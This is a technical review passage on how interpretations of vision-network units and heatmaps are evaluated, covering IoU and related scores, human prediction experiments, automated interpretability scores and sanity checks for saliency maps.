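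The unit may also do well at some threshold between the two extremes, but we can't tell from one very strict threshold and one loose one. Suppose that the activations for Monarchs and for other images both follow bell curves with the same spread. Rates of 95% and 4% then put the two averages about 3.4 standard deviations apart. A threshold that only half of the Monarchs exceed would give about 620 hits and 250 false alarms, so 71% of the images that activate the unit would be Monarchs. Real activations often have longer tails than a bell curve, so fc6.1199 may do much worse than this.

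Gale and colleagues found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and they conclude that convolutional networks for image classification don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This is reasonable if a "detector" is a unit whose firing means that the object is probably there. But units that fall short of this standard can still carry a lot of information about objects. Suppose two units each fire on 95% of Monarchs and 4% of other images, and their errors are independent. Both fire together on about 1,120 Monarchs and 1,150 other images, so about half of the images on which both fire are Monarchs. A later layer that combined these two with a few more such units could recognise Monarchs reliably, even though none of the units is a detector on its own.

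### Synthesized images and "bus" units

Gale and colleagues also asked people to interpret synthesized images for units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5. People consistently saw an object for fewer than 5% of these units, or at most 12 of the 256. Using Network Dissection, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 49 object detectors in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on the same dataset.

The cutoff of 0.04 probably explains part of the gap, and the pictures probably explain another part, because a unit may respond mainly to one kind of object even if its synthesized image is unrecognizable. Units that respond to textures or parts would also fail this test, as they should, because the claim being tested is that the units detect objects. I think the result is strong evidence against naming conv5 units from synthesized images, and weaker evidence that the layer has few object units.

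Gale and colleagues found that the units Network Dissection scores highest for "bus" were also unselective when checked against ImageNet's classes. The objection that the two methods measure different things is stronger here, because Network Dissection compares the regions where a unit is active with outlined buses, while an ImageNet photograph has one label for the whole image. If a street scene labeled "traffic light" also contains a bus, a bus unit's correct response to the bus counts as a false alarm.

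Counting by image is also harsher on a convolutional unit than counting by pixel. Suppose that a unit's map exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of positions, and that we say the unit fires on an image if any of the 169 positions does. If these positions were scattered independently, the unit would fire on

$$1 - 0.995^{169} \approx 57\%$$

of all images. Real activations cluster, so the true share is lower, but a small stray response still counts as a whole false alarm when it would have cost only a few pixels in the IoU. Neither problem affects fc6.1199 much, because it has one value per image and few photographs from other classes are likely to contain an unlabelled Monarch. For the bus units, someone could look through a random sample of the apparent false alarms and count the buses.

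### What judging top images measures

Oikarinen and colleagues show that most measures for evaluating names have the same form, although they look very different. For a given unit and name, they write down two lists with one entry per image. In these lists, $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ records whether the name applies to that image. The evaluation is a function of the two lists. Studies differ in this function, in who or what supplies $c$, in whether an entry stands for an image or a pixel, and in the probe dataset. The paper fits evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme, some of them on language models.

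A common practice is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether a name fits. The share of images they approve is the top-image agreement, which depends on $c_i$ only for images in the top group. Two names that apply to the same top images get the same score, however much they differ on other images, and the name "photograph" gets a perfect score for every unit. Using more raters or more careful ones doesn't help, because they still don't see the images outside the top group.

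Some studies, including the one by Bau and colleagues, use a single verdict for each group of images, which doesn't quite fit the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues regard this as a less precise version of asking the same question about each image separately.

For the imaginary pet unit described earlier, the IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so only the correct name has a perfect score.

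### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two tests that any score should pass. Both tests take a correct name for a unit and introduce errors into the name's labels.

The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. In the experiments, a score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

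The results below are averages over eight sets of units from vision and language models:

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-image agreement | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Concept coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Informedness | 64.2% | 99.5% | no |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
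| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |

Of the 18 scores in the study, only the last five in the table pass both the experimental and theoretical versions of the two tests. F1 is the harmonic mean of agreement and coverage. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots these two proportions against each other. Correlation and cosine similarity compare the two lists directly, without converting the activations to yes or no.

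The paper lists a rescaled informedness, $(J+1)/2$, as "inverse balanced accuracy". Informedness shows the quality of the Monarch unit, but it can't be used to reject a name that is too narrow. Suppose again that the unit fires on 95% of Monarchs and 4% of other images, and that we call it a detector for "Monarchs facing left", which describes half of the Monarchs. The right-facing Monarchs that activate the unit then count as false alarms, but they are so few among 720,000 other images that informedness only drops from 0.910 to 0.909. IoU, counted by image, drops from 0.039 to 0.020.

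Most of the failures are due to the base rate, the share $\gamma$ of images that contain the concept. Suppose a unit fires on exactly these images, and we double the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones at random. Half of the positive labels are then wrong, and IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever the value of $\gamma$. Accuracy, the share of images on which unit and label agree, falls only from 1 to $1-\gamma$. For an ImageNet class, $\gamma$ is about 0.001, so a label that is wrong on half of the images it marks has an accuracy of 0.999. More of the scores passed on a dataset of birds where every concept appears in at least 5% of the images.

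CoSy's two scores, AUC and MAD, fail the missing-labels test. CoSy uses them because its control photographs count as negative examples even though some contain the concept, which means some labels are missing. A score that is insensitive to missing labels is useful for such data, but it also fails to reject names that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage on generated images and agreement with human raters, then combining the two in an F1 score.

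### How far the tests can be trusted

When a real name is too broad or too narrow, the error is seldom random, so the paper repeats the tests with real WordNet categories on the output units of a vision transformer. Replacing each class with the next broader one, or a broad class with its largest subclass, gave nearly the same results. Agreement did not fall for any unit when the name became too broad.

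Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. IoU averages 93.6%, but for the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, it fell for only 56.8% of units when labels were missing, little better than chance. A very strict threshold could cause this. For example, IoU is 0.048 with the Monarch unit's top 60 images. Removing half of the labels at random lowers it to about 0.045 on average, but quite often raises it by chance.

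The tests also need a correct name for each unit. For an output unit, this is its class. Nobody knows the correct names of hidden units, so the authors used the class with the highest IoU. This gives IoU an advantage in the two sets of hidden convolutional units, which come from a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. None of the networks is an AlexNet, so the study doesn't repeat the measurements of Gale and colleagues.

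### Picking out the correct name

A further experiment avoids the spoiled labels. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known concepts, paired each one with every candidate name, and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair beat every incorrect pair, and random scores would get close to 0. These are the averages over ten setups:

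| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Informedness | 0.81 |
| Concept coverage | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Top-image agreement | 0.67 |

F1 and IoU share a row because one determines the other:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

F1 rises whenever IoU does, so both put the names in the same order.

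IoU is barely ahead of coverage here, even though coverage fails one of the tests. The average depends heavily on which wrong names are among the candidates. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates for the output units of a vision transformer, agreement and IoU both reached 0.999. No class in this list contains another, so a name that is too broad can't get the top score. With 400 broader categories and units for them added, agreement fell to 0.08, IoU to 0.88 and correlation to 0.94. A researcher who tests a score on a flat list of classes could easily conclude that agreement is sufficient.

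Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the strength of each activation, whereas IoU only uses whether the activation exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity also uses activation strength, but it has a serious flaw, because its result fell below 0.05 when the authors added 1 to all activations of a set of concept units. The next layer could cancel such a shift completely, so the shift carries no information about what the units respond to. Correlation didn't change because it subtracts the average first.

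This experiment includes only output units and units trained on a concept. Hidden units may behave differently, and the paper warns against relying too strongly on this ranking for them.

### A sound ranking with a poor winner

IoU seems to be a respectable score for ranking names, but deciding whether the best name is good enough is a different task. Network Dissection uses IoU for that too, and accepts names that fit badly. Suppose a unit has an IoU of 0.05 with "bus", 0.03 with "car" and 0.02 with "road". "Bus" may well be the best of the three names. But an IoU of 0.05 means 19 errors (misses and false alarms combined) for every hit, and an IoU of 0.04, Network Dissection's cutoff, means 24.

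A stricter standard would require a unit to have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The denominator of the IoU, which is the sum of all three, would then be less than three times the number of hits, so the IoU must be above 1/3. None of the showcase units on the Network Dissection project page exceeds 1/3. Applying this standard directly to pixels would be unfair because blurred outlines lower the IoU of good units too, but blurring hardly explains a score of 0.04.

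Ranking names by IoU is better supported for whole images than for pixels. In experiments with known concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues used entries that each stood for an image or a word, and they tuned the activation threshold on a small sample of units. Network Dissection compares pixels at a fixed threshold, and with that setup Losch and colleagues found that the top-ranked name was wrong for all four of their example units. A high IoU rank is therefore a good reason to examine a name further, provided the numbers of misses and false alarms are reported with it.

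### Asking people about more than the top images

When Oikarinen and colleagues published their tests, they knew of no study with human raters that used a score that passed them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) then ran one in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*). They measured the correlation between a unit's activations and human judgements of which images the unit's name applies to. Raters saw 15 images at a time and selected those that showed the concept.

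Earlier studies kept to the top images mainly because of cost. Having three people check a single name against all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600. A random sample is cheaper but nearly useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of containing any examples. The authors therefore favoured images where the activation was unusual and where SigLIP, a model that matches text to images, indicated that the concept was present. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. This method needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same error and cut the cost to $0.72 per name, with two raters for each of 90 images.

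Human error creates another base-rate problem. In a trial with easy concepts such as "lizard", raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. For a concept with 50 examples among 50,000 images, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. A majority vote of three such raters would still wrongly mark about 2,300 images if their errors were independent.

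To deal with this, the authors use Bayes' rule. If a concept has a prior probability of 1% and two raters both say that it is present, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31,$$

so even two votes in favour leave it more likely that the concept is absent. The authors calculated their results once with this uniform prior and once with SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. The second version was more accurate in their trials, but it is no longer a purely human judgement.

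They tested names from five methods on 100 random units each from the last block of a ResNet-50 and from a vision transformer. These are the average correlations for the ResNet-50:

| Method | Uniform prior | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 |

MAIA is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, though the study limited it to one concept per unit. Linear Explanations came first again on the transformer, with scores of 0.15 and 0.24.

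These values are low. A correlation of 0.21 means the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the result, and a yes-or-no label can't match a graded activation perfectly. But even when SigLIP alone judged the images, the best single-concept names reached only 0.24 on the ResNet-50. Names that combined several weighted concepts did better, at 0.29 for the version of Linear Explanations that uses class labels. This suggests many of these units respond to more than one concept.

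Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models start from the strongest activations and often return detailed descriptions that don't apply to the weaker ones. Network Dissection scored only 0.12 in the automatic comparison, and the human study did not include it. The researchers blame the low score on Broden, which lacks the animal species that late units in an ImageNet network respond to. They expect the method to do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes.

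## Experiments on what people can predict from the pictures

The raters in the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues read a name and judged which images it applied to. In another kind of experiment, participants look at a unit's pictures without a name, then predict which of two new images activates the unit more. The unit's activations determine the correct answer, so nobody has to decide whether "lamps" is a good description. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

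People can sometimes do better than guessing without any pictures of the unit, so accuracy alone does not show what the pictures contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore defines the utility of an explanation as a difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

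### Choosing the more strongly activating image

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) say in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that they were the first to measure how well people predict the activations of intermediate units. They used GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, and defined a unit's activation as the average over its activation map. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's activation range, and participants clicked the one they thought belonged with the strongly activating images.

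The pictures on the sides were either feature visualizations or ordinary photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, but participants did better with them:

| Pictures of the unit | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment I (10 people): nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Experiment II (23 people): nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
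| Experiment II: one strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The margins are two standard errors. Without pictures of the unit, participants scored close to chance, so the 92% accuracy depended almost entirely on the pictures. Participants were also more confident in their correct answers with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster. They scored higher with photographs in both experiments, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the score for synthetic images differed by ten points between the two.

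Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on units hand-picked for their clear visualizations than on random units, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is only weak evidence that published examples are typical.

One might object that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the two test images were also photographs. For example, if a lamp unit's top images often show bedside tables, a participant can correctly pick the test image with a bedside table without knowing whether the lamp or the table excites the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should tell us how a unit behaves on natural images. This is a good reason to use photographs for predicting activations, but it doesn't establish which part of a photograph causes them.

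### What a correct choice shows about the name

Suppose that a participant decides that the unit responds to some property, such as "lamp". The participant then picks the test image that shows this property, and guesses if both images or neither show it. If a share $a$ of the strongly activating test images has the property, and a share $b$ of the weakly activating ones, the expected accuracy is

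$$a(1-b) + \tfrac12\bigl[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\bigr] = \tfrac12 + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 92% therefore requires a difference of 0.84 between $a$ and $b$, and any property with this difference would produce it. For the lamp unit that Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet, "lamp" fits 84% of the top images. If it also fits 4% of the weakly activating images (an invented figure), a participant looking for lamps would be right 90% of the time. If "bright thing indoors" fits 94% of the strong images and 10% of the weak ones, a participant looking for bright things would be right 92% of the time. The vaguer property gives slightly higher accuracy, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two a participant was looking for.

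Concept coverage does not affect the result either. The Monarch unit of Gale and colleagues had a top-image agreement of 0.98. If the strong test images came from the top of the unit's range, a participant looking for Monarchs would choose correctly about 99% of the time, even though the threshold that gives this agreement excludes more than 95% of the Monarchs. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the task as approximately measuring AUC, which is not among the five scores that passed their tests.

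Participants may choose the correct image without having a name in mind. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when people identified the correct image, and that they did not know how people had done it. Easy units seemed to have pictures of clear shapes or parts of objects, whereas difficult units had varied pictures or matched no human concept.

If the pictures looked meaningful but had nothing to do with how the unit responds to new images, participants would score near 50%. The 92% score shows that the pictures contain information about the unit that people can apply to photographs they have not seen, provided those photographs are as extreme as the test images.

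### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, changed the task so that recognising an object was no longer enough. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it left the activation as high as possible in one copy, and where it made the activation as low as possible in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so participants had to work out which part of it activated the unit.

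The analysis included 50 Mechanical Turk workers in each of five conditions and units from nine layers. One group saw feature visualizations, one saw photographs, and one saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw photographs that were blurred except for the patch that most affected the unit, and a fifth saw no pictures of the unit.

Without pictures, the workers were right 60 ± 3% of the time. They were right 67 ± 4% of the time with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of picture. The pictures therefore improved accuracy by about seven points, and no kind was significantly better than another. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, because the two first authors, who designed the task, took it themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the workers.

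The workers who saw no pictures beat chance because a photograph itself contains clues about what a unit might respond to. Choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered gives 63% accuracy, as does choosing the copy whose covered area had less variation in colour and brightness. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet workers who saw the pictures scored only about four percentage points higher.

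The blurred photographs are this study's closest equivalent to top images with highlighted regions, since they show which patch of each photograph drives the unit. They did not measurably help people find the important patch in a new photograph. The margins of error are wide enough that the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but if highlighted regions isolated the cause as clearly as they seem to, the gain should have been larger.

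Accuracy varied widely between units. It was close to chance or just above it for most, but high for a few, including one whose pictures seem to share a yellow and black pattern. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation, so some of the difficulty comes from pairs of copies that produce nearly the same activation. A square of fixed size may also cover a lamp along with half a bed, so some pairs could be hard to judge even for a participant who knows exactly what the unit responds to.

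Feature visualizations, which should leave out incidental objects such as bedside tables, were no better than photographs in this task. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, cite these experiments and the human study by Gale and colleagues as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of feature visualizations. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) uses a similar experiment with 191 participants, including a control group without pictures, to evaluate a newer method of synthesizing such images.

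### Larger and newer networks

All of these results come from GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Units in a larger network might be easier to understand, because the network can give each property its own unit instead of making several share one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by using the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. Two of the nine were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and have no convolutional units in the sense used here.

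At least 63 people per network passed the quality checks, and about 30 people judged each unit. When the pictures of a unit were photographs, accuracy was around 80% for every network. None was clearly better than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly worse. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for all seven convolutional networks, so the main result of Borowski and colleagues also applies to networks other than the one they tested. The researchers did not make this comparison for the two transformers because there was no generally accepted way to synthesize such images for them.

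The study's results also depend on how it selected participants. Of more than 130,000 responses, only 76,000 passed the quality checks. Some failed only because the worker had already taken part, but the rules also excluded anyone who did not get all the practice trials right by the second attempt. This is a reasonable way to remove careless workers, but it may also remove attentive people who are bad at the task. The 80% therefore describes people who had already shown that they could do the task. The rules were the same for every network, so they should not affect the comparison much.

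The test images in the main experiment were again the most extreme ones in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two ResNet-50 networks, using the same pictures of each unit but test images at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of its activations. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where only one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. Accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance.

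The same property may be present in these images but harder to see, or the unit may respond to something else in this range, as the invented unit for cat faces and car fronts did. Zimmermann and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely because the distribution of activations falls away smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. However, two groups of images with overlapping activations can also produce a smooth curve. In either case, we cannot use an accuracy of 80% on extreme images to estimate how well people understand a unit's weaker responses. Units that were easy with extreme images did not reliably remain easy in the harder version, so we also cannot use a good result in the easy test to identify the units people understand best overall.

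### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with asking participants to choose between two images. Participants can use the weakly activating pictures to reject the wrong answer. For example, if these pictures show corn and so does one of the test images, participants can infer that the other is correct without knowing what activates the unit.

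To test how much this matters, they replaced the strongly activating pictures with photographs from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the weakly activating ones. If participants relied on the strong pictures, they should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Participants in the original study had scored 83% and 80% for these networks.

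Colin and colleagues argue that each network should be compared with its own baseline, and that this reverses the ranking. ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer 26.4. But ResNet-50 has less room to improve, since its baseline is 60%. It gains 23 of the 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score (57.5%), and the transformer gains 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%), so the two are about level by this measure. It is safest to conclude that the experiment cannot rank networks that are only a few points apart.

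Whether elimination is a fault depends on the claim being tested. What leaves a unit inactive is a fact about the unit that top images alone do not show. But that fact does not support a name such as "lamp detector", which is a claim about what activates the unit.

### An interpretability score without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, by the 2023 study's estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, let a program take the test instead. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating pictures of a unit, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two test images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a test image and a set of pictures, the program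 computes

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-), \qquad p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr).$$

$\Delta(q)$ is high if the test image looks more like the strong pictures than the weak ones. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in $\Delta$ between the two test images into a probability $p$ of choosing correctly, which is 0.5 if the two values are equal. The Machine Interpretability Score of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test images. Its only free parameter, $\alpha$, controls how strongly a difference in $\Delta$ moves $p$ away from 0.5. The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units for which they had human results.

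The score tracks human accuracy closely. In the 2023 study, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. The human scores for individual units are imprecise. If people judge a unit correctly 80% of the time, the accuracy measured from 30 responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/30}\approx 0.07$. The researchers estimate that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

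They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. For GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units, worse on random units, and worst on the lowest-scoring units. Across individual units, the correlation between the score and human performance was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the predictions came before the human results.

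Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classify images more accurately tended to have lower scores, and the same trade-off appeared within networks as they trained. These results go considerably further than the 2023 study, which could show only that nine networks did not improve with scale, but they depend on how closely the program matches people.

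DreamSim compares whole images without identifying what the strong pictures have in common. If it can match human accuracy this way, people could in principle also do well by judging general resemblance, without identifying any concept. The program was calibrated and evaluated mainly on extreme test images, so its scores have the same limits as the human ones.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed a different automated measure, a simulated version of the experiment that compares a test image only with the most similar of the unit's nine top images. For a unit that responds to both cats and cars, this seems less strict than an average, because a new cat has to resemble only one of the cats and doesn't have to resemble any of the cars. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*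 (2025) proposes separate measures of how clear the common theme of a unit's top images is and whether they contain several distinct meanings, and compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

### Heatmaps and the predictions of a whole network

Class heatmaps need a different test because they concern the network's decision for one image. A participant could see several images with their heatmaps and then predict how the network will classify a new one. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how useful such methods were to 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so a good result for Grad-CAM in one application would be weak evidence that it helps in another. The researchers conclude that refining existing heatmaps will not be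 enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

This fits the wider literature. Borowski and colleagues reviewed human studies of explanations for a model's decisions and found only slightly more with positive results than with inconclusive or negative ones.

A more practical question is whether an explanation helps people notice when the network is wrong. HIVE, a framework for evaluating visual explanations with people that Kim, Meister and colleagues published in 2022, applies this question to both heatmaps and prototypes, which are example patches that some networks compare with parts of the image. As a baseline, if a network is right 80% of the time, a user who believes every prediction will also be right about 80% of the time. An explanation is useful only if it lowers the user's trust in the wrong predictions more than in the correct ones. A heatmap that highlights a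 bird may look equally convincing whether the network has named the right species or the wrong one.

Programs can also score heatmaps, but these scores have been less successful than the one for units. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automated scores with results from human experiments. The scores did not clearly separate the explanation methods or reflect what makes an explanation useful to people. Researchers therefore need to check an automated score against human results for each kind of explanation it is used for.

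### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that are closer to the kind of claim made in a caption. They tested six vision transformers, so the results do not carry over directly to convolutional units. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to re-express a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, hoping that each feature has one meaning.

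Participants saw a feature visualization, nine top images and heatmaps of where the feature fires. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. The score depends on the percentile $p$ of the heatmap's value at that place, and on the percentile $p_\mu$ of its average value:

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu\\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

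If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75. A click on a place with an average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance level. But random clicking has an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.4 in this example. Chance is therefore below 0.5 for features that fire in a small area, and it still differs between features.

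In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A model computed how well each description matched the regions where the feature fired most strongly, which the study calls plausibility. Another model computed how similar different people's descriptions were. The table shows the results, with the click scores as percentages:

| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement between people | Confidence |
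|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, trained on large collections for use in many tasks. All four did worse than the ViT-B of the same size trained on labels. Their performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable they were. Features tended to be easier to understand if they fired in a small, compact area, or if they came from a network whose broad groupings of objects resemble human ones.

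People were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other network's, yet their clicks were the least accurate and their descriptions agreed the least. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether people had understood the pictures, which is a problem for anyone who names units by looking.

Clicks test what a person expects in a new image, so they are good evidence that the person knows where a feature will fire. But people may click on the main object by default, and a rule based on the main object also did well in the occlusion task. The plausibility score compares a description with only the nine top images, so it has the same limit as top-image agreement.

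Testing the name itself requires people who see it without the unit's pictures, as in the 2025 study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Their combined savings on images and raters cut the estimated cost of checking 1,000 unit-name pairs from $108,000 to $720. At that rate, checking 100 names costs about $72, roughly what the researchers paid to generate 100 names with MAIA ($65 for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer).

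In trials on five units, the low-cost estimate of the correlation was off by about 12% on average with a prior from SigLIP and about 16% with the uniform prior. Errors of this size partly cancel out over 100 units, which is enough to compare naming methods, but they matter more when judging a single unit. The workers were also not specialists. They can easily check a name such as "lizard", but if a unit responds to one species of lizard, they may reject the correct name because they cannot recognise the species. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend expert raters for such cases.

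## Testing whether the picture reflects the network

All of these experiments assume that the pictures depend on what the network has learned. A class heatmap might trace the outline of a lamp because the lamp influenced the prediction, or because the method traces outlines in any photograph, regardless of the network. Viewers can't tell which by looking at the heatmap.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

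In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a heatmap for an image, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it does not depend on the learned weights, so it can't show what the network has learned.

They used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). In Inception v3 they started at the class scores and worked down towards the pixels in 17 steps, randomizing one more block of layers each time. They also tried randomizing a single layer and leaving the others intact. These are the results for six methods:

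| Method | How it computes the heatmap | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | weighted sum of the last layer's activation maps | map changes |
| Gradient × input | gradient multiplied by the pixel values | signs change, outlines remain |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients summed on a path from a blank image to the photograph, multiplied by the difference between the two | signs change, outlines remain |
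| Guided backpropagation | gradient with negative values set to zero at every ReLU | almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | almost none |

Adebayo and colleagues count the first two methods as passing and the last two as failing. The result for the middle two depends on whether the comparison includes signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps stayed similar when signs were removed, and a bird was still recognizable in the maps of its photograph after several blocks had been randomized. The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input. In MNIST images the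 background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Another measure the researchers used, structural similarity (SSIM), scores how alike two images are patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 were among the most similar to the originals, along with those of the two methods that failed.

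In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. These networks memorized the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps also changed this time, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

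### Why untrained networks draw outlines

For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

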